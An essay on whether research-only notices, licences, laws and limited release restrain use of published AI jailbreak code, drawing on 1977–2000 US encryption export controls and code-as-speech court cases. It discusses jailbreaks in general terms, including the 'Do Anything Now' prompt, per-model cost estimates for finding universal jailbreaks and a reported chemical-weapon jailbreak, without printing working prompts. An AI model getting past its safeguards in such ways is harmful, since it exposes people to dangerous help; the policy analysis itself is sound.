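# What use restrictions on published attack code for AI models can and cannot do

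## Attack code and the ways to restrict it

Attack code for AI models is software that produces or applies jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that make a model give answers its safeguards should refuse. Researchers write it to measure how well those safeguards hold. Many then publish it, often with a notice that it is for research only and sometimes under a licence that forbids harmful use. Governments, courts and programmers fought over encryption software and hacking tools for decades before chatbots existed, and that history provides evidence on whether such restrictions change what people do.

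A researcher about to upload such a program to GitHub, the code-sharing site, could most easily add a sentence to the project's description saying that the code is for research. Attaching a licence that lists forbidden uses takes a little longer. The researcher could also keep the code private and send copies to people who ask and seem legitimate, or report the jailbreak to the model's developer, wait for a fix and then upload the code.

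Researchers differ in how they release such material. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, promises its code without access restrictions but no collection of the prompts the code generates. For *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, the researcher kept the exact prompts private but offered the full material to other researchers on request. The researcher told no developer beforehand, reasoning that the general approach was already widely known. A survey of attack papers, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), found that some had open code, some had embargoes (agreed delays before publication) and some had disclosure statements. It holds that the field would benefit from a more uniform norm, though it does not say which practice is right. It also recommends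 that researchers pursuing its open questions consider contacting model providers before they publish.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and where the model runs

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add checks around them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, lists filters for requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before a reply goes out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses access controls and later reviews how people have used the model.

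A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, and a narrow one works for only a few. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum gives the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as an example of a universal jailbreak. The same text worked for questions about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content. FAR.AI instead counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests within a single domain, so two reports of a "universal jailbreak" may describe different things.

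The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak varies enormously between models. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, it estimated $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one for either model at more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and an expert would do better. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. AISI has also found vulnerabilities in every system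 it has tested. Safeguards make misuse harder, and attack code matters because it can make misuse easier for people who could not have written the code themselves.

A developer's options for dealing with a jailbreak depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once, watch for suspicious requests, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence, notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that developers cannot make users install a corrected version. Hosting sites can take copies down, which the report rates as a significant barrier for many casual misusers but a weak one for motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere.

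People who download a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Anyone who can get one of these models has little need for a jailbreak, so restricting attack code mainly protects hosted models. However, attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in a similar hosted one. If they tested the hosted model directly, its developer might notice them.

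### The technique, the code and the prompts

A researcher who publishes a jailbreak may release the technique as described in a paper, the code that carries it out, or the working prompts that the code produces. Using the technique requires the skill to program it from scratch. Using the code requires the ability to run software and perhaps money for computing time. A prompt only has to be copied and pasted, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* gives this as the reason for releasing the code but withholding the prompts. The paper also describes the method as simple enough to rebuild.

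Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to have discovered it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A deep insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it, while code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could reconstruct it from the paper. The least skilled are "script kiddies", who run other people's attacks without much understanding of them. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, before chatbot jailbreaks were a field of study, but a working jailbreak prompt is plainly the kind of release that helps this least skilled group.

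Proposals for grading jailbreaks now make the same distinction. CNAS proposes that the US government rate each jailbreak partly on "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and treats an openly published prompt as more widely diffused than an openly published technique. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking gives the full discoverability score to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity on that scale.

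A restriction on one of the three may leave the others unrestricted. Copyright, for example, covers the text of a program but not the method behind it, so a licence on the code cannot stop a competent reader of the paper from writing their own version.

### Who imposes a restriction and who can enforce it

| Means | Who imposes it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Research-only notice | The researcher | Nobody, unless the hosting site acts under its own rules |
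| Responsible-use licence | The copyright holder | The copyright holder, by suing |
| Law | A legislature or government agency | Prosecutors and regulators, and in some cases private plaintiffs |
| Limited release | The researcher | The researcher, by refusing a copy |
| Report before publication | The researcher, often on the developer's terms | The developer, by fixing the model |

A notice carries no legal terms. GitHub recommends but does not require that people who post potentially harmful security research describe the danger in a disclaimer, and ignoring the disclaimer itself carries no penalty. GitHub can cut off access but seldom does. Its rules forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, but they welcome research code that has both good and bad uses. If abuse of such code is very widespread, GitHub may restrict that particular copy, usually by requiring a login and,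 where feasible, only temporarily.

GitHub adopted this policy after it was widely criticized for removing a researcher's attack code in March 2021. The code exploited ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Exchange, the mail server software made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Chinese state-backed hackers were using those flaws at the time to break into servers around the world. The Hacker News (2021), a security news site, reported that GitHub responded to the criticism by narrowing its rule to code that forms part of an active attack.

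A responsible-use licence, such as those in the RAIL family of AI licences, lets people copy the code only if they avoid a list of harmful uses. The copyright holder can sue someone who breaks this condition, but has to learn of the breach, find out who committed it and pay for a lawyer.

Laws bind even people who never agreed to any terms. The United States once required a government licence to export encryption source code, and in June 2026 it used another export control to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak. A government can regulate the code, the person who misuses it, or the model.

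Limited release takes effect earlier than any of these, because users can't get the code until the researcher agrees to share it. How long the restriction lasts depends on what other people do. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. A University of Washington team shared the largest version of its fake news generator, Grover, only with researchers who requested it by email, then released it to everyone several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe describe both cases.

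Reporting before publication, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure, places no condition on the user. If the developer fixes the flaw during the embargo, the code that later appears is less useful against that model, whoever runs it. The researcher can start this process but cannot complete it alone. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that jailbreakers mostly either sign a confidentiality agreement that keeps their findings secret indefinitely or post them on X.

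### A test and four users

A restriction has an effect if it changes what a user does or what others can do to that user afterwards. For example, a notice might make a student reconsider using the code, without any court case. A licence that a firm ignores still has an effect if the copyright holder then wins damages.

The answer depends on the user, and four of them cover most of the range:

- A company with lawyers has someone who reads licences, and it has a name, an address and money to lose.
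- A careless hobbyist means no particular harm and skips the terms, but may well give up at a login page or an unanswered email.
- An anonymous criminal is already breaking more serious laws than copyright. Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.
- A foreign state employs its own researchers, may find the technique unaided, and sits beyond the reach of another country's courts.

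These users differ in skill, which determines how much the published code helps them, and in how easily anyone can hold them to account, which determines whether a notice or a licence restrains them. Skill and accountability are not closely linked. The company may be highly skilled and is easy to sue, while a criminal of middling skill gains a great deal from ready-made code and has little to fear from its licence.

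A restriction can be useful even if it stops only hobbyists, so it would be a mistake to judge every restriction by whether it would stop a foreign state. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against focusing on the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have far less talent and computing power.

### Arguments for and against publishing

Restrictions also have drawbacks, because publishing attack code helps scientists repeat each other's experiments. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported that this was often impossible because many papers withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or relied on commercial models that kept changing. In response, the researchers built a public collection of working prompts, which they shared with leading AI companies before releasing it. They thought the release was safe because the code for most attacks was already public, most of the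 information the prompts extracted was available through search engines, and developers could make their models more resistant by training them on the prompts.

The last of these is the strongest, since it gives defenders something they can use directly. The point about search engines was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is weaker now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons.

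Publication also puts pressure on developers who ignore reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Some researchers in that position publish to force a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave understand the temptation but consider publishing a powerful jailbreak unsafe, because others can use it to extract dangerous information until the developer fixes it.

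Attackers can use published code against conventional software soon after its release. In December 2025, they used demonstration code for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*.

Defenders of publication often borrow their argument from computer security, where openness has a good record. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that openness works there because a patch is usually easy to write, removes the flaw completely, and spreads quickly. They doubt that AI research in general meets these conditions, since much misuse of AI exploits human habits, which are on average harder to change than software. Jailbreaks of hosted models are closer to the software case than most of the cases they had in mind, because one company can change the model for everyone.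 It is less certain that the change will remove the flaw completely. CNAS holds that every model remains vulnerable in principle, and that good defences only make attacks harder to find.

Ethics statements commonly claim that one more paper adds little to what attackers already have. This is often true of a single paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should disregard it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. FAR.AI's toolkit gives some idea of the combined effect of the field's separate decisions. It recombines known building blocks, and for some of the jailbreaks that succeeded in July 2026, those blocks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.

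## Control of encryption research and source code, 1977 to 2000

In the 1970s, researchers outside government began publishing new methods of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government tried to slow the spread of these methods by asking academics to let an intelligence agency read their papers before publication, and by requiring a licence to export encryption software. Both policies ran for years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about who complied with them.

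Encryption, unlike attack code, protects whoever uses it. Officials worried mainly that it would protect foreign governments whose messages they wanted to read. Controlling it posed much the same problem as controlling attack code, because an encryption program is also text that anyone can copy.

### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments and armed forces, so the United States classed it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the licensing system that followed. They were not neutral about it, because Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, which now secures internet commerce, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that sold products abroad.

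The Commerce Department controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and considered whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The State Department controlled exports of munitions, and took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Anyone exporting a munition needed an individual licence that named the product and the final customer, and approval could take weeks or months. The law did not require officials to consider whether refusing a licence would be effective, so they could refuse even if the buyer would get equivalent equipment from another country.

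The rules also covered technical information. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials applied them to academic talks inside the United States, reasoning that a foreigner in the audience might carry the information abroad.

This system made little sense for a person who only wanted to publish a program. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, first asked the State Department about his small encryption program in June 1992. EFF, the digital-rights group that backed his later lawsuit, says the rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sent five more requests in July 1993, and the department answered them all with a single decision that October, more than fifteen months after his first letter.

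### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published several papers on encryption and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

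The letter had no legal force, but it frightened people. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes what happened at Stanford, where Martin Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work. The university's lawyer concluded that they could legally publish but advised against letting the students speak. His reasons were that Stanford might find it harder to justify paying the students' legal bills, and that a long court case would do more damage to a young researcher than to a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on stage while Hellman gave both talks.

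At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the inventors of RSA, a public-key system that later became a mainstay of internet security, stopped sending out their paper while lawyers looked into the matter. They later resumed, according to a panel convened by ACM (1994), the computing profession's main American society. The government prosecuted nobody. Meyer's letter changed who spoke and delayed some photocopies, but the research still came out.

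The government's next attempt did have legal force. The University of Wisconsin had applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date. After public protests, the government withdrew the order that June. A similar order on three engineers in Seattle, who had hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler, lasted until October.

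### Voluntary review by the NSA

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter, wanted a law that would restrict encryption research much as existing law restricted atomic secrets. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs says the bill was "dead on arrival". According to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that the existing arms-export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. Inman could therefore only ask for voluntary cooperation.

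In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to work out terms. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered but rejected compulsory review. None of them had sought security clearance, so they couldn't judge for themselves how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a request.

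The plan they settled on in 1981 was a trial, and it worked as follows:

1. The NSA would consult the relevant technical societies and say which research areas it wanted to see.
2. Authors would send the agency a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
3. The agency would return it promptly, with any proposed cuts, changes or delays and as much explanation as it could give.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

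Neither authors nor journals had to take part, and they could ignore the result if they did.

Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. In a minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. Review in fact stayed voluntary, and the government put its effort into controlling products.

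Researchers used the scheme. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, and that it had raised national security concerns about two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Foley, citing a congressional hearing in March of that year, gives 25, which may be an earlier count. Either figure is substantial for a field that then had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Taking part put little burden on authors. MIT already sent its encryption papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside colleagues for comment.

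Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences, because encryption researchers mostly knew one another, a single agency cared about their work and understood it, and worrying papers were rare. The NSA was not satisfied with the arrangement, because it thought that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field.

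Accounts differ on what became of the scheme. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. The ACM panel wrote in 1994 that review was continuing. It said that the NSA made few requests, that authors had sometimes agreed not to publish, and that there had been no lasting chilling effect on the research community. The National Research Council also said in 1996 that review remained in effect, but it relied on the ACM report for the history, so this is not independent confirmation. Probably nobody ever formally ended the scheme, and it covered a smaller and smaller share of the field as the field grew.

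The record of the NSA's voluntary review is also hard to interpret. In 1989 the agency said it had approved about 93 percent of the papers it reviewed, which suggests that reviewers were not heavy-handed. But authors chose whether to submit papers, and those most likely to defy the agency had no reason to.

### How one paper escaped

Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977, was working for Xerox by 1989. He had written a paper on encryption fast enough to run in software without special equipment. Xerox executives told the *New York Times* that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it. The NSA said it had no record of any review. Xerox held the paper back and said this was a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

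By then Merkle had given copies to several colleagues, and one of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide over Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. His announcement, Gilmore (1989), *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, alleged that the NSA had threatened to take its business away from Xerox, and added, "Happily, however, I do not sell anything to the NSA." He also offered to mail a printed copy to anyone who sent him $10, which he said made the paper published and therefore exempt from export control.

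Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Xerox decided not to sue, and Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges. Whatever the NSA said to Xerox, it had no comparable influence over Gilmore, and one person in his position was enough to make the paper public. Any arrangement in which a reviewer can only ask for silence has the same weakness. When a researcher reports a jailbreak privately, though, the developer can at least use the delay to change the model.

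### PGP and the printed book

Source code was harder to contain than papers because anyone who received it could run it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in the encryption field, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad, where volunteers helped write later versions.

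A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether the release had broken export law. The government dropped the case in early 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason. He had faced possible prosecution for years, and the investigation had not affected the copies already released.

Diffie and Landau think the decision may have come about because MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface chosen to be easy to scan. The government never challenged the book. It avoided claiming that printed source code lacked free speech protection under the First Amendment, and insisted only that it could control the same code in electronic form.

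The State Department had already applied this distinction in 1994, when an engineer named Philip Karn asked about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department ruled that anyone could export the book, including the source code printed at the back, but that a floppy disk holding that code needed a licence. Karn later took the matter to court.

Code on a disk runs at once, while someone has to type or scan a printed listing and then correct the errors. That will put off casual users, which is a reason to restrict code on disk but not in print. But only one person or group has to do the work. In 1997 Zimmermann's company exported a new version of PGP as a set of printed books. By the project's own account, more than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages. They then posted the result for everyone, and after that the rule no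 longer hindered foreign users.

### Encryption made elsewhere

Export controls also depend on foreigners being unable to get the product from someone else. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong encryption that American companies could not freely export.

The survey counted products on offer. It didn't measure how many customers bought them or how well they worked, though critics of the controls sometimes treated it as if it did. It is still good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could find encryption outside the United States. Many of these companies could also build on American designs. Foley points out that because the government could not restrict ideas and publications, foreign firms could make their own versions of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which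 the US government had published in the 1970s for its own agencies and for business.

### What the controls did achieve

Despite the limits shown by PGP and the survey, export controls kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for years, because large American companies obeyed them.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve exports of products with keys of no more than 40 bits. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit message in about a month by trying every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a message encrypted with DES, which used 56-bit keys, would take about 65,000 times as long.

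Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption at home and a weaker one abroad, but most companies had good reasons not to do this. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Two versions cost more to build and had to work with each other, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker product. Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls therefore also limited strong encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

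The NSA denied this. In written answers to a Houston reporter, which Abernathy (1992) published as *The NSA Papers*, it said it knew of no case in which the export rules had prevented an American firm from making or using encryption equipment in the United States. It also said it approved over 90 percent of the encryption products the State Department referred to it. Both statements may well be true, but they don't address the complaint. A company that expects a refusal designs a weaker product before it applies, or doesn't apply, and neither choice appears in the agency's figures.

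A better objection is that customers didn't much care about security. Inman recalled that far less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had feared, which he attributed to a lack of demand. Diffie and Landau partly agree, saying that companies would have paid for two versions if American customers had wanted security badly enough. Some of the weakness of 1990s products would have existed without export rules, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Even so, two prominent opponents of the policy judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

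### The later cost of export-grade encryption

Browsers and web servers included an "export-grade" option, with encryption weak enough to satisfy the rules, so that American and foreign systems could communicate. Many operators never removed the option after the government relaxed the rules in 2000, and it was still present fifteen years later.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could force some connections between modern browsers and servers to use export-grade encryption, which an eavesdropper could then break. Internet scans at the time found that more than a third of web servers with certificates trusted by browsers were vulnerable. Two months later another team announced Logjam, a related attack, and found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Operators cut these numbers quickly once they knew. The government had long since abandoned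 the policy behind export-grade encryption, but the weak option still put ordinary users at risk, including Americans.

The controls weakened a protective technology and harmed people who had never tried to evade them. This kind of harm is easy to overlook when judging a restriction. A restriction on attack code could cause similar harm on a smaller scale if it kept testing tools from defenders, though it would not leave a deliberate weakness in every product.

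### Which users the controls restrained

The controls had the most effect on companies with lawyers. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), written by lawyers for business readers, still advised that "no responsible company" should start exporting based on that ruling, and that companies should keep applying for licences. A firm with foreign sales and government contracts had too much to lose by ignoring the rules. The 2026 export control on Claude Fable 5 relied on the same kind of leverage.

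University researchers, who could be identified but had less money at stake, complied less consistently. Many sent papers to the NSA when it asked politely, but Diffie and Landau say that most ignored the law requiring licences to put code online.

The export rules applied to whoever sent the code abroad, so a careless hobbyist, such as a student in Oslo who downloaded PGP, had little reason to think about them. But most people never looked for PGP. They used the encryption that came with their browser, and if they had the export version, they got weak protection without choosing it. The controls affected these people because the companies that obeyed them made weak encryption the default in their export products.

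Criminals could get strong encryption if they wanted it. Inman recalled that drug dealers were the only buyers of encryption besides governments in the 1970s, and after 1991 PGP was free. Criminals who did not bother to install it may have been easier to intercept, which surely helped police and intelligence agencies to some degree, but these sources do not measure how much.

Foreign states with their own codebreakers could design their own systems, and those without them could buy from a handful of specialist firms, not all of them American. The United States itself had licensed its main field cipher machine of the Second World War from a Swedish company. The controls probably mattered most for governments and state companies that bought ordinary office software and didn't think hard about its security.

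The controls worked only where they shaped software defaults, and attack code has no equivalent. The government wanted to keep encryption from becoming universal, so it could tolerate a few thousand enthusiasts with PGP as long as Microsoft and IBM complied. Jailbreak tools don't come preinstalled, so the people who use them have sought them out and are more like the PGP enthusiasts than like the people who accepted whatever encryption their browser offered.

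### The 2000 rules and the rule today

The government retreated in stages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption while government agencies held spare keys, but few people wanted it. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department. It then offered to let companies export 56-bit DES fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop products that let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

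In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it in 1999. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that this let the executive branch keep its authority over exports, and that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

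They also give three deeper causes. The internet had created a demand for encryption that the government couldn't ignore. Open-source software, which loose groups of programmers around the world write and share freely, left officials with no single manufacturer to hold responsible. And the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but it would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build in strong encryption.

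The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, largely stopped restricting exports by key length. Companies could export mass-market products after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than thirty days. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks stayed under tighter control. Publishers no longer needed a licence for source code that anyone could download free of charge, and only had to notify the Commerce Department when they posted it.

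The present rule is looser still. Publicly available encryption source code falls outside the export regulations, though in some cases the publisher must notify the government by email. Since March 2021 the Commerce Department has required that notice only when the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly meaning secret or home-made methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published.

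## Court rulings on source code as speech, 1996 to 2026

In 1995 and 1996 three Americans sued the government over the licensing rules for encryption code. They argued that source code is speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore protects it. Courts have mostly agreed that source code can be speech, but this has protected publishers of code less than they hoped. In 2001, for example, an appeals court accepted that a program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it from a website.

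Programmers write source code in languages such as C or Python, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Source code can therefore explain a method to people and, once compiled, make a computer carry it out. Judges have disagreed for thirty years about how far this second function should reduce source code's protection as speech.

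### Karn and Bernstein

Philip Karn challenged the State Department's decision to control the source code from *Applied Cryptography* on disk but not in print. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995. Judge Richey (1996) ruled against him the following March in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the government treated as munitions, so Richey would not consider whether it made sense to treat a disk differently from a book. The bar did not cover Karn's constitutional claims, but Richey called them "meritless". He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, and held that the rule passed the fairly lenient test for laws not aimed at a message. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government changed the rules.

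Daniel Bernstein, the Berkeley student who had waited more than a year for an answer about his encryption program, did better at first. The program, Snuffle, filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to make a political point by showing how easily someone could build an encryption program around a hash function, which reduces a piece of data to a short fingerprint. The rules restricted encryption programs but not hash functions.

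In April 1996, less than four weeks after Karn lost, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco became the first judge to hold that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she struck down the State Department's rules as applied to encryption software. The government had just moved regulation of most encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein amended his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel held the new rules unconstitutional too. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Snuffle, then suspended her order while the government appealed.

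On 6 May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld Judge Patel's decision by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion on 30 September and agreed to hear the appeal again before a larger group of judges. The opinion therefore did not establish that code is speech, although many people still cite it as the case that did. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it.

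Bernstein argued that the looser rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled against him in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. After eight years, the case ended without a binding appellate ruling. The government had twice changed its rules during the case and, intentionally or not, avoided a defeat that would have bound every federal trial court in California.

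### Licensing and prior restraint

The withdrawn opinion's reasoning is still worth reading because it rests on Supreme Court decisions that remain in force. A prior restraint is a government rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They are especially suspicious of licensing because people who need an official's permission tend to censor themselves, and an official can easily hide a bad reason for refusing.

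In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Fletcher first asked whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without waiting for a refusal. Bernstein could if the scheme gave officials wide discretion over speech and was closely enough connected to expression. The scheme clearly gave officials that discretion, because they could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

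The connection to expression was harder to show. Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers that they used source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. The government replied that it cared only about what the code did, and Fletcher answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. Her example now resembles a chatbot prompt, which is ordinary language that also operates a machine.

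A licensing scheme can still survive if it has strict procedural safeguards. Fletcher took three from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship:

- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the speech should be stopped.

The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards. Officials had ninety days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and courts could not review a refusal. Fletcher did not need to decide whether the government also had to start the court case itself, which judges disagree about.

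She also noted a narrow national security exception, under which the government may stop a publication that would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That wording comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government did not claim that Snuffle met this standard.

### Junger and intermediate scrutiny

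Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code.

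The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled for the government in July 1998 and said he disagreed with Patel, as Venable (1998), Karn's law firm, reported to the court in Karn's case. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin's decision in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

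Martin did not conclude that Junger could therefore post his programs. He said that judges should weigh what the code does when they decide whether a restriction is justified, and that they should use a test called intermediate scrutiny. This test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It applies to laws that are "content-neutral", meaning that the government can justify them without reference to what the speech says. Such a law survives if:

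- it serves an important or substantial government interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it does not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law aimed at the message itself. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, and it usually loses.

Martin also required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them. For encryption, the parties would have had to argue over whether the controls still did any good after PGP had spread abroad. The court did not reach that question or decide whether the old or the new rules were constitutional. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules of January 2000.

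### Corley and the order to take code down

DVDs in the late 1990s used encryption called CSS, which allowed only licensed players to show the film. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online worked out how to undo it. Johansen seems to have wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed, but their program, DeCSS, also let people copy films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers called *2600*, wrote about the program on his website that November and posted its source and object code at the end of the article. He said that leaving out the code would have been like writing about a picture without printing it.

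Eight film studios sued Corley under the part of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids supplying technology designed mainly to bypass protections on copyrighted works. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley to remove DeCSS and stop knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order in 2001.

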